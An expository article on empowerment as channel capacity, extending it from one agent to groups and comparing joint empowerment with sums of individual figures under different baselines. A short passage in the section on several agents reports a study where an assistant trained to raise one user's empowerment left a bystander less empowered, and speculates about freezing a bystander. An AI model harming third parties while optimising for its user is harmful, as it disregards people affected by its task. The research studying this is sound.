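# Joint empowerment of several agents, and why it is not the sum of their individual empowerments

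## Empowerment of a single agent

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much difference an agent's actions can make to the future. The idea comes from information theory. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent and the later state of the world as the message received, and empowerment is the greatest amount of information that could get through. If everything an agent can do leads to the same result, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two results, it has 1 bit. Joint empowerment applies the same measure to a group by treating everyone's combined actions as the message. It can be higher or lower than the sum of the members' individual empowerments, depending on how their actions interact and what each member can rely on the others to do.

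Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose utility function, a rule for which situations an animal or robot should prefer when nobody has given it a task. They had noticed that good Othello players keep many legal moves open, high-ranking chimpanzees have a wider choice of mates, and people with money can do more things. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the early work, gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

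### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Picture a panel with two buttons and one lamp. The left button turns the lamp red and the right button turns it green.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone looks at it. The entropy of the lamp's colour S is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of each colour. A lamp that is equally likely to be red or green has an entropy of 1 bit. A lamp that is red nine times in ten and otherwise green has about 0.47 bits, and one that is always red has none.

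Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once an observer knows which button the person pressed:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here A is the action and H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains after learning A. If the wiring is reliable, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the lamp. That entropy depends on how often the person presses each button. On the same panel, someone who presses the two buttons equally often passes 1 bit to the lamp with each press, while someone who presses left nine times in ten passes only 0.47 bits.

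Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any probability distribution over the actions would give, C = max I(A;S). For this panel it is 1 bit, whatever the person usually does.

Capacity also distinguishes influence from correlation, which mutual information alone does not. Mutual information is symmetric, so a person who watches a lamp and presses the button of the matching colour would show a full bit of it without affecting the lamp. The companion paper *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) points out that capacity presupposes complete control over the input, and describes an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. In practice, measuring capacity means setting the action by hand and recording what follows, rather than collecting correlations.

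Empowerment is this capacity for the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to the state n steps later:

Eₙ(r) = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Sₙ | r)

Here r is the present state of the world, Sₙ is the state after the last action, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on whole action sequences. In the 2005 definition, Sₙ is the reading on the agent's own sensor, while much of the later work uses the full state of the world. The agent fixes its sequence before starting, so each sequence counts as one big action. With five moves and five steps, there are 3,125 sequences. Salge and colleagues call this the open-loop version. Letting the agent react along the way can raise its empowerment, as Capdepuy showed by example in 2010.

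### Counting outcomes, and what noise does to the count

When each action has exactly one result, H(S|A) is zero, so empowerment is the largest entropy that the agent can give to the outcome. With K reachable outcomes, entropy is largest when all of them are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and giving each sequence a probability of 1/K, so its empowerment is log₂ K bits. An agent that can reach eight distinguishable states therefore has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether it has eight actions or eight hundred, because actions with the same result add nothing.

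Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an infinite grid that can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.93 bits for five steps (61 cells).

Noise can lower an agent's empowerment without reducing the number of states it can reach. Suppose an agent can aim at any of eight cells in a ring, but half the time it lands on the next cell clockwise instead of its target. It can still reach all eight cells, but wherever it aims, 1 bit of uncertainty remains about where it will land, so its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2. It can achieve those 2 bits by aiming only at every second cell, which leaves four targets whose possible landing places don't overlap. Even infrequent errors can lower empowerment substantially. If the lamp on the two-button panel shows the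 wrong colour one time in ten, the panel's capacity drops from 1 bit to 0.53.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states, which need not be a whole number. In one state of a three-state example, the agent has two actions whose possible outcomes partly overlap, so the effective number of outcomes is 1.71 and the empowerment is about 0.77 bits. In the second state, the two actions always lead to different places, so the effective number is 2. In the third, the agent's actions make no difference, so the effective number is 1 and the empowerment is zero.

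Not knowing the state of the world can reduce empowerment just as noise does. Suppose the wires behind the panel run straight on half of all days and cross on the other half. A person who knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment, but a person who doesn't know has zero, because for them either button gives red half the time. Salge and colleagues state as a general rule that an agent unable to tell the states of the world apart never has more empowerment than the average for an agent that can. The rule applies directly when other agents are present, since another agent may be the one who crosses the wires.

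### What an agent could do and what it does

The distribution that attains the maximum is used to measure empowerment, not to choose the agent's behaviour. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent driven by empowerment only calculates how it could affect the world, and that its actual actions follow a different distribution. In the method of *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the agent uses the maximising distribution for internal planning, then acts on a separate policy that a planning algorithm derives from the empowerment values.

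Empowerment uses the maximum over action distributions because an even distribution, though simpler to compute, can understate an agent's influence. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With an even distribution, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the maximising distribution gives half its weight to the last action. The gap can widen with longer horizons. In their three-state world, the state with two distinct results keeps an effective number of 2 at every horizon they tried. Under an even distribution, the number falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because so many of the longer action sequences end in the state that the agent cannot leave.

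Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under its actual behaviour, with no maximum taken. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this quantity is a lower bound on capacity. Capacity depends on the state, the dynamics and the set of available actions, but not on the agent's habits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which credits the distinction to Capdepuy, illustrates it with a hiker. On a summit with trails leading off on every side, the hiker has high capacity just by standing there, but can have high effective empowerment only by setting off down different trails on different occasions.

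The literature does not always distinguish capacity from the mutual information under actual behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information under the policies that everyone follows. It illustrates this with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and claims that the key-holder has the higher effective empowerment even if it chooses never to leave. That looks wrong by the paper's own formula, because an unused key changes no future state and so adds nothing to the mutual information under actual behaviour. The key raises the capacity instead.

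*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment because it requires only samples of how the agents already behave, not a search over behaviours that nobody has tried. However, a contented person with a fixed routine scores close to zero, and so does a prisoner. Capacity separates the two, but it idealises people, so someone who has no idea that the right-hand button works still gets 1 bit. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that capacity leaves out people's limited rationality and has no clear connection to the goals they might want to reach. Both complaints seem fair to me, but capacity is still the right tool for asking what is possible.

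### Horizon and sensor

Computing empowerment requires two settings. One is the horizon n, the number of steps the agent takes. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues mapped, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in an open cell. At ten steps it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the map begins to show which cells are central. A short horizon can miss important differences, since an agent in a small closed room can have the same one-step empowerment as one in an open field. A very long horizon removes the differences between cells, because once the agent has time to reach every cell from every other, each cell scores log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits.

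*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) criticises the measure for relying on an arbitrary horizon, since n is a free choice. The same paper gives a more awkward case, in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon although one gives the agent more control over its path. The suggested repair is to use the whole trajectory as the channel's output, instead of a single later state. But if the trajectory is recorded in enough detail to contain every action, all action sequences become distinguishable, and every state gets the same score again.

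The other setting is the sensor, or more generally the choice of which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different outcome from turning it with the right, and answer that it depends on what the agent perceives. If only the visible page counts, the two actions have the same outcome. If the feeling of the moving hand also counts, they have different outcomes.

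In their grid world, an agent that can both push and see a box has an empowerment of up to 7.79 bits near the box over a horizon of five steps, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent cannot see the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box, even though it can still push the box. A box that cannot move lowers empowerment slightly because it blocks some paths, whether or not the agent can see it. Comparing two agents' empowerments, or adding them, requires using the same horizon and the same list of outcomes for both.

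### From one agent to several

People share rooms, firms and infrastructure, so what one person does can change what another can do. This matters more now that researchers propose AI systems that preserve or raise human empowerment without having to guess at human goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that write code alongside a person. Most of this work involves one assistant and one human. Yang and colleagues added a bystander to simulated grid worlds and trained the assistant to raise only the user's effective empowerment. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. They compare this to a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for one manager.

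Judging such a system requires a figure for the people together, but Heitzig and Potham note that the capacity measure does not come with a way to aggregate across several humans. Adding the individual figures works in the simplest case. Two people at separate panels, each with their own lamp, can produce four combinations of colours, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If both panels act on the same room and each person has 1 bit, whether the pair has 2 bits depends on how many distinguishable states the four pairs of presses lead to, and on what we assumed the other person was doing when we calculated each 1-bit figure.

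## Defining empowerment for a group

When two people act on the same room at the same time, the room's next state depends on both actions. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, reduced this situation to three variables: one agent's action A, the other agent's action B, and the next state of the world R. The probability of each next state r, given actions a and b, is p(r|a,b).

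Information theorists call such a table a multiple-access channel, in which several senders send signals to one receiver, such as many phones transmitting to the same mast. Here the agents are the senders and the world is the receiver. One agent's empowerment is the capacity of a channel with one sender, so a group's empowerment is the capacity of a channel with several.

### What the two-agent model leaves out

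Each agent senses the world, acts on it and senses it again. When two agents share a world, both of these loops run through the same environment. Capdepuy and colleagues call the environment a "choke point", because whatever either agent does has to pass through it before it reaches anyone's senses. To study that point alone, they made several simplifications:

- Both agents sense the full state. A sensor can lose information about the world but can't add any, so the model gives an upper limit for agents who see less. It leaves out changes that one or both agents fail to notice.
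- Only one step takes place. Neither agent can react to the other, or send the other a message by altering something in the world.
- The starting state never varies. This rules out the panel whose wires cross on half of all days, and also two people who know different things about the present.
- Everything the agents know in common beforehand goes into one variable, C, which is the only possible cause of any correlation between their actions. The model doesn't cover how they came to share C, or what sharing it cost them.
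- There are only two agents.

Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results hold in worlds with memory, partial sensing or more agents. The definitions are easier to extend to such worlds.

### Joint and independent-choice empowerment

Joint empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the pair of actions to the next state:

E_joint = max I(A,B;R), over all distributions p(a,b)

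The maximum runs over every probability distribution on pairs of actions, including those in which the two actions are correlated. For example, the two agents could watch the same coin toss, then both press left on heads and right on tails.

Independent-choice empowerment is the same maximum over a smaller set, in which each agent randomises alone:

E_ind = max I(A,B;R), over distributions of the form p(a)p(b)

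Capdepuy and colleagues call these the joint capacity and the total capacity, so in their paper "total" names the smaller figure.

Joint empowerment is at least as large as the empowerment the agents can reach by choosing their actions independently, because every distribution of the form p(a)p(b) is also a distribution p(a,b), and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The difference, called the coordination gain, is therefore never negative. In the small channels that Capdepuy and colleagues sampled, coordination never more than doubled the capacity. They also prove that the gain vanishes if one subtracts the information already in the shared signal.

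When each pair of actions has exactly one result, joint empowerment is again log₂ K for K reachable states. Independent-choice empowerment can fall short of log₂ K, because two people who randomise separately can't always make all K states equally likely. Suppose two people each have a switch, and a display shows only how many switches are on. The display has three readings, so joint empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the two people choose separately, they do best when each turns their switch on with probability ½. The display then reads 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits.

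Both group values are at least as large as one member's empowerment when the other follows a fixed habit that doesn't depend on the first member's choice. The mutual information splits into two parts, I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A), and the second part, which B adds, is never negative. Both maxima include the case where A behaves in the way that maximises I(A;R) while B follows its habit, so neither can be lower than A's empowerment in that case.

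### Two people in separate rooms

Two people in separate rooms, each with a switch for the lamp in that room, have 1 bit of empowerment each and 2 bits together, like the two people at separate panels. The next state R consists of both lamps, X in the first room and Y in the second.

The sum is exact here because neither switch affects the other lamp, and it stays exact even if the switches are unreliable. As long as each lamp depends only on its own switch and the faults in one room have nothing to do with those in the other,

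I(A,B;X,Y) = H(X,Y) − H(X|A) − H(Y|B) ≤ H(X) + H(Y) − H(X|A) − H(Y|B) = I(A;X) + I(B;Y)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty about two lamps together is never more than the sum of the uncertainties about each. The two sides are equal when the lamps vary independently, which happens when the two people choose independently. Joint empowerment, independent-choice empowerment and the sum of the two individual empowerments are therefore equal. If each lamp ends up in the opposite state to its switch one time in ten, each person has 0.53 bits and the pair has 1.06.

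Coordination can only reduce the mutual information in this case. If the two people always make the same choice, the lamps always match, so only two of the four states occur and the mutual information is at most 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues call channels of this kind non-interfering. They find the same 2 bits, with or without coordination, for two agents on a line who can each step left or right and are too far apart to collide.

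The formula assigns a joint empowerment to any set of people, even if they don't know each other or are in different cities.

### More members and longer horizons

For n agents, joint empowerment is the maximum of I(A₁,…,Aₙ;R) over all distributions p(a₁,…,aₙ), and independent-choice empowerment is the maximum over products p(a₁)p(a₂)…p(aₙ). The same one-line proof applies. If only the first two of three agents can confer, the maximum is over distributions of the form p(a₁,a₂)p(a₃), and the result lies between joint and independent-choice empowerment.

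Over several steps, each member has a sequence of actions. If all members fix their sequences in advance (the open-loop version), both definitions apply unchanged.

In the closed-loop version, people watch what happens and respond. Ordinary mutual information no longer measures influence, because the actions now depend on earlier states as well as affecting later ones. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, dealt with this by using directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) takes the same version as its starting point. Directed information counts only the influence that runs forward in time. At each step, it takes what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already revealed, and it adds these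 amounts up:

I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀,…,Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t = 1 to T

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a person's empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over all policies that may respond to the history. This maximum is never smaller than the open-loop value, because a plan fixed in advance is one of those policies. For joint empowerment, Aₜ is the combined action of all members at step t, and the same argument holds.

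Their version also counts the whole trajectory of states instead of only the last one, which can greatly change the empowerment. If the two people in separate rooms set their lamps three times in a row, the last state can take four values, or 2 bits, while the trajectory can take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 values, or 6 bits.

Feedback makes independent choice harder to define for a group. In a deterministic world with a known starting state, a group that plans together gains nothing by watching, because its plan already determines everything it will see. People who choose separately can't predict one another, so each can learn about the others' choices by watching the world and adjust the next action to fit them. Capdepuy and colleagues note that feedback likewise gives the senders in a communication channel a common source of information. They expect that in a model with many steps, the history of the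 run would become part of C. Independent-choice empowerment therefore describes people with no shared signal only if they act once or fix their plans in advance, since with feedback the state of the world is a shared signal.

### Choosing the sensors, the members and the outsiders

Anyone who applies these definitions has to decide whose senses count. In the example of the separate rooms, the pair has 2 bits if the output is the state of both lamps. If the output is only what the person in the first room can see, the pair has 1 bit, because the second person's switch changes nothing the first person can see. If the output combines what both people see, the pair has 2 bits again, but this falls to 1 if the second person is blindfolded, even though the second lamp still goes on and off.

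Using the shared state gives every member the same list of outcomes, but changes that no member will notice then count toward the group's empowerment.

A group is defined by the set of action variables that the maximum covers. Capdepuy and colleagues use the same diagram for two agents and for a single agent with two actuators, so a person with one hand on each switch has the same joint empowerment as two strangers with a switch each. The definition assumes no collective mind, common purpose or agreement. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) describes joint empowerment as the agents' collective empowerment "if seen as a single organism", but that is only a way to picture the formula.

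Group membership matters most when some of the agents are machines. Suppose an automatic system runs both lamps and ignores the switches. The two people then have a joint empowerment of zero bits, but adding the system to the group raises it to 2 bits. Someone who wants to know how much influence the people have kept must leave the system out of the group.

Leaving an agent out requires an assumption about what it will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who consider a robot assisting one person, give the robot a fixed policy and average over it:

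p(s′|s,a) = Σ π(b|s) p(s′|s,a,b), summed over the robot's actions b

Here a is the person's action, s and s′ are the current and next states, and π(b|s) is the probability that the robot takes action b in state s. The robot's behaviour is then part of the person's environment.

The result depends on that policy. Suppose a caretaker can cut the power to both rooms, and the state includes the position of the main switch as well as the lamps. If the caretaker always leaves the power on, the two people have 2 bits of joint empowerment. If the caretaker cuts it at random half the time, they have 1 bit, and if the caretaker always cuts it, they have none. Counting the caretaker as a member raises the figure to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because the three of them can reach five states, which are the four lamp combinations with the power on and darkness with the power off.

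The outsider's assumed policy need not match its actual behavior. Yang and colleagues compute the user's empowerment as though the bystander moved at random, although the simulated bystander in their training runs follows a planned path. They suggest that an assistant trained with this assumption has less reason to freeze the bystander in place.

### Three quantities under one name

Papers use "joint empowerment" or "multi-agent empowerment" for three different quantities.

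This section defines a group's empowerment as the capacity of the combined channel. Van der Heiden and colleagues use the same quantity, which they write as the maximum of the mutual information between everyone's combined action and the next state. They use it partly because it needs one calculation for the whole group instead of one for each pair of agents. They also point out that it is an upper bound on each agent's own empowerment. Their notation is ambiguous, though. They write the joint policy as a list with one policy per agent, which, read strictly, means the maximum is taken only over independent choices, while the picture of the group as a single organism suggests that the agents can coordinate their choices.

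Yang and colleagues use "joint empowerment" to mean a sum. In preliminary experiments, they trained an assistant to increase the user's empowerment plus the bystander's, with equal weights. They add that choosing the weights is difficult because it is unclear whom to prioritize. They cite van der Heiden and colleagues (2020) for this objective, but that paper doesn't define joint empowerment as a sum of individual empowerments. It sums transfer empowerments instead. Transfer empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action, so it is high when, for example, a listener reliably responds to a speaker's messages. A follow-up by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, adds up the transfer empowerment that each agent receives from all the others and includes the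 total in the agents' reward. This total measures how responsive the agents are to one another, not how much they can change the world.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compute a separate capacity for each agent. They model the group as an interference channel, in which every sender has its own receiver. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future, and the other agents' actions add noise. In one of their examples, two pendulums are linked by an elastic tendon, and each agent senses only the angle of its own pendulum. Because an agent's empowerment depends on how the others act, Shah and colleagues use an iterative algorithm to find an equilibrium, a set of action distributions in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution. This gives a value for each agent but not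 for the group as a whole.

The three quantities are equal in the example of the separate rooms, but they differ for the display that counts switches. Each individual figure in the table is based on the assumption that the other person's switch is on at random half the time.

| Quantity | Separate rooms | Display that counts switches |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the combined channel (Capdepuy and colleagues, van der Heiden and colleagues) | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
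| Sum of individual figures (Yang and colleagues) | 1 + 1 = 2 bits | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit |
| Each agent's own capacity, with the others as noise (Shah and colleagues) | 1 bit each | 0.5 bits each |

Each person has half a bit because the display reads 0 or 2 half the time, which reveals both switches' positions, and reads 1 the other half, which reveals nothing about either switch alone. The sum also depends on the assumption about the other person. If the other switch always stays where it is, each person can choose between two readings and has 1 bit. The sum is then 2 bits, more than a display with three readings can carry.

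## What each member's figure assumes about the others

For the display that counts switches, changing the assumption about the other person's switch doubled the sum. The sum of the individual empowerments is therefore undefined until we state the baseline, which is what each calculation assumes about the other agents.

One person's channel comes from averaging p(r|a,b) over the other person's actions, where each action b has probability q(b), as with the robot's fixed policy earlier. The world determines p(r|a,b), but whoever does the calculation has to choose q.

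### Four baselines

Four choices of q are common or natural:

- The others stay idle, so q puts all its weight on an action that counts as doing nothing. Shah and colleagues use this baseline when their agents pick a move. Each agent chooses the action that gives it the most empowerment at the next step, with everyone else's action held at zero.
- The others act at random, and nobody sees what they did. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean (2018)*, which designs computer-game opponents that try to lower the player's empowerment, assumes that the player is equally likely to make any move.
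- The others' actions are fixed and known. Idleness is a special case, but the fixed action can be any other, such as a colleague who is already leaning on the door.
- All members are at an equilibrium, where each one's probing distribution (the one that measures its capacity) is a best response to everyone else's. Shah and colleagues measure empowerment this way, so their method assumes that the others are active when it measures an agent's empowerment, and idle when the agent decides what to do.

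### A lock, a lamp and a light with two switches

Two people each have a button, and a lock opens only if both press. Together they can open it or leave it shut, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit.

If we calculate each person's empowerment assuming the other is idle, neither can open the lock, so each has 0 bits. If we assume the other is pressing, each decides whether the lock opens, so each has 1 bit. The sum is 0 bits under the first assumption and 2 bits under the second.

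The random case takes a short calculation. Suppose the other person presses half the time, and the first person presses with probability p. The lock then opens with probability p/2. When the first person doesn't press, the lock certainly stays shut, and when they do, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so

I(A;R) = h(p/2) − p

where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. This is largest at p = 2/5, where it equals log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. The sum for the two people is 0.64.

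A second device is a lamp that lights if either person presses. Each person has 1 bit if the other is idle, because they then control the lamp completely, and 0 if the other presses, because the lamp is then on regardless. If the other presses at random half the time, each again has 0.32 bits. A third device is a light that is on when exactly one of the two buttons is pressed (an exclusive-or). Each person has 1 bit if the other's action is fixed and known. If the other presses at random half the time, each has 0, because their own press doesn't change the light's 50% chance of being on.

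| Device | Joint empowerment | Sum, other idle | Sum, other random and unseen | Sum, other known to press | Sum at an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 2 | 0 or 0.48 |
| Lamp that needs either | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 or 0.48 |
| Exclusive-or light | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Separate rooms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lock and the lamp have mirror-image rows because they are the same channel with the labels swapped. The lock is shut unless both members press, the lamp is lit unless both refrain, and only the name of the idle action differs. The idle baseline therefore depends on a convention about what counts as doing nothing, which isn't always obvious. A person holding down a spring-loaded valve is pressing in one sense and just carrying on in another.

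The random baseline also depends on a convention. If each person at the lamp has ten buttons, nine of which do nothing, neither can do anything new. But someone who picks a button at random now lights the lamp only one time in ten, so the other person's figure rises from 0.32 to 0.76 bits, and the sum rises to 1.53. Extra buttons with no effect never change their owner's empowerment, but they change everyone else's if "random" means that all buttons are equally likely.

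The equilibrium column has more than one value for the first three devices. At the lock, if each person presses about 39 percent of the time, neither can raise their own figure by changing, and each has 0.24 bits. Both people never pressing is also an equilibrium, with 0 bits each, because pressing achieves nothing while the other person refrains. The exclusive-or light has a range of equilibria. If one person presses half the time, the other has 0 bits whatever they do, so any behaviour of theirs is a best response. The first person then has 1 bit if the other never presses, and 0 bits if the other also presses half the time.

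Salge and colleagues describe the same variety for agents that act to maximise their own empowerment. In some worlds one agent can gain only at another's expense, in others selfish agents all end up with high empowerment, and in others they settle into something like a Nash equilibrium. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which their algorithm reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, but these conditions are for the linear channels with Gaussian noise that they use. The equilibrium isn't unique in general, as the lock and the exclusive-or light show.

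### When the baseline makes no difference

The separate rooms give 2 bits throughout because neither person affects the other's lamp. More generally, the baseline doesn't matter as long as the outcome reveals each person's own action, whatever the others did.

Capdepuy and colleagues have an example with two agents side by side on a line. In one version each must step left or right, and a step into the neighbour's cell fails unless the neighbour moves out of it. The agents can get in each other's way, but the four combinations of moves lead to four different arrangements. Anyone looking at the result can tell which way each agent tried to go, so each has 1 bit under any assumption about the other, and the pair has 2. (This version has no idle action at all, so the idle baseline isn't even available.)

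If the agents can also stay put, the sum of their individual empowerments depends on what each figure assumes about the neighbour. The nine combinations of moves lead to only six arrangements, so joint empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the neighbour stays where it is, an agent can step away or remain, which gives it 1 bit. If the neighbour steps away, the agent can reach three cells, which gives it 1.58 bits. The individual figures therefore sum to 2 bits if each assumes that the neighbour stays, and 3.17 bits if each assumes that the neighbour steps away. Joint empowerment lies between these sums, so the pair is superadditive under the first assumption and subadditive under the second.

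### A two-sided rule

There is a pattern behind the table. Suppose the two people choose independently, and calculate every quantity under that one pair of distributions. Then

I(A;R) + I(B;R) ≤ I(A,B;R) ≤ I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A)

The left side adds up each person's influence when the other's action is unknown, and the right side adds up each person's influence when the other's action is known. The pair's joint influence always lies between the two sums.

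The proof starts from the split used earlier, which is called the chain rule:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A)

The same rule, applied to the information that B shares with A and R together, can take those two variables in either order:

I(B;A) + I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(B;A|R)

The two people choose independently, so I(B;A) is zero, which leaves I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(A;B|R). Putting this into the chain rule gives

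I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R) + I(A;B|R)

The last term is a mutual information, so it can't be negative, which proves the left-hand inequality. Swapping the roles of A and B gives I(A;R) = I(A;R|B) − I(A;B|R), so I(A;R) is at most I(A;R|B). Substituting this bound into the chain rule proves the right-hand inequality.

The term I(A;B|R) is how much the two actions reveal about each other once the outcome is known. If the exclusive-or light is on, then learning that one person pressed shows that the other didn't, although the two chose independently. Two people's individual figures can be summed with the other's action unseen or with it known. The joint quantity is exactly halfway between these sums, and I(A;B|R) is its distance from each. If each person presses their button on the lock half the time, the sum is 0.62 bits with the other unseen and 1 bit with the other known, and the joint quantity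 is 0.81 bits.

By the chain rule, the two people's figures add up to exactly I(A,B;R) if one person is measured with the other's action unknown, and the other is then measured with the first one's action known. The two have different baselines, and either can go first. At the exclusive-or light, when both press half the time, the person measured first gets 0 bits and the other gets 1.

The inequality extends to any number of members who choose independently. By the chain rule, the group's total is a sum of one term per member, which is that member's contribution when the actions of the members counted before it are known. Knowing more of the others' independent actions never lowers a member's contribution, so each term is at least the member's figure with no one else's actions known and at most its figure with everyone else's known. The midpoint property is guaranteed only for two members.

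*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) reports an early grid-world experiment on how knowing more about the other agent affects empowerment. Two L-shaped agents moved on an eight-by-eight grid whose edges join up, and each agent's sensors received between 0 and 6 bits about the other's position. When the agents were too small to collide, this information made no difference. When they could collide, each agent's empowerment rose with the number of bits shared. The figures were below about 0.016 bits, because the calculation treated each agent as blind to its own starting position, and on such a grid the agent's final cell then gives almost no information about which way it moved. The experiment supports the direction of the inequality but gives little evidence of its size in ordinary settings.

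### What the rule doesn't cover

The inequalities require independent choices. Suppose the people in the separate rooms both follow the same coin toss. Each lamp reveals both actions, so I(A;R) and I(B;R) are 1 bit each and sum to 2, but together the pair transmits only 1 bit. Once one person's action is known, the other's adds no information, so the sum on the right is 0 and both inequalities are reversed.

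The rule also requires the same pair of distributions in every term. Empowerment is a maximum, and maximising each person's figure separately against a default usually gives two different pairs. With the lamp that either person can light, the first figure assumes that A varies while B is idle, and the second assumes the reverse, so no single pair fits both. Each figure is at most the joint empowerment of 1 bit, but their sum can exceed it, and here it is 2 bits. The other side of the rule fails for the lock, where each person's figure is 0 when the other is known to be idle. The sum is therefore 0, but the joint empowerment is 1 bit.

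The random baseline has the same problem. For the lock and the lamp, its sum of 0.64 bits happens to be below the joint figure. But with nine useless buttons added for each person, the sum for the lamp is 1.53 bits, even though a lamp that can only be on or off allows at most 1 bit.

The right-hand inequality limits empowerment when people choose independently, but it does not limit joint empowerment. Suppose two people each have a dial with 31 positions, and a screen shows the number if the dials agree and stays blank if they don't. The screen has 32 possible readings, so two people who can coordinate have 5 bits. If one dial is fixed at a known position, the person at the other can choose only between that number and a blank screen, which is 1 bit. The two individual figures add up to 2 bits, so independent choice can't give more than that. A group whose members have to match one another's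 choices can therefore be superadditive even against the most generous baseline. Coordination gives at least 2.5 times as much empowerment as independent choice in this example. It never gave more than twice as much in the channels that Capdepuy and colleagues sampled, so that limit doesn't hold in general.

### At an equilibrium, the sum never exceeds joint empowerment

The equilibrium baseline avoids the problem of separate distributions. Each member's figure is a maximum over that member's own behaviour, with everyone else's held at the equilibrium. But the behaviour that attains one member's maximum is the same behaviour that the others' figures assume for that member. All the figures therefore belong to a single set of independent distributions, and the left-hand inequality applies:

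sum of individual figures at equilibrium ≤ I(A,B;R) at equilibrium ≤ independent-choice empowerment ≤ joint empowerment

Shah and colleagues give each agent its own sensor, and the argument still holds. A's sensor alone gives at most as much information about A's actions as both sensors together, so the sum of the agents' figures is at most the capacity from all their actions to all their sensors, given the same limits on how strongly each agent can act.

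The inequality does not show how large the shortfall is, which is 0.52 bits at one equilibrium of the lock, 1 bit at the other, and anywhere from 0 to 1 bit at the exclusive-or light.

### Matching the baseline to the question

The idle baseline measures what a member can do alone. It suits a person who will be working alone, such as a night guard, but it is a poor guide to people who normally work together. For example, two people who open a vault together every morning both score 0, because neither can open it alone.

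If we want to know what an agent can count on, it is natural to assume the worst about what the others will do. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) uses alpha-effectivity, a concept from social choice theory. Under this concept, a group has power over a set of outcomes if it can guarantee a result in that set, whatever everyone else does. Each person at the lock can guarantee that it stays shut, and each person at the lamp can guarantee that it lights. Nobody at the exclusive-or light can guarantee anything alone.

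If empowerment is the smallest capacity that any behaviour of the other person would leave, it is 0 bits for each person at all three devices. This worst-case figure leaves out the ability of the person at the lock to keep it shut. Such a veto is valuable, but the figure only measures how many outcomes someone can choose between. An advantage of worst-case figures is that their sum can't exceed joint empowerment when the actions are finite in number. An equilibrium then always exists, the figures at that equilibrium add up to at most joint empowerment, and no one's worst-case figure is higher than their equilibrium figure.

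People often know more about the others than the worst case assumes. If the others' habits are known, q can be those habits, as when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over their robot's policy. They also point out that capacity describes coding over many repeated uses. The 0.32 bits at the lock therefore apply to someone who knows that the other person presses half the time and who can spread a message over many attempts. If that person simply wants the lock open, they have a one-in-two chance on any single morning.

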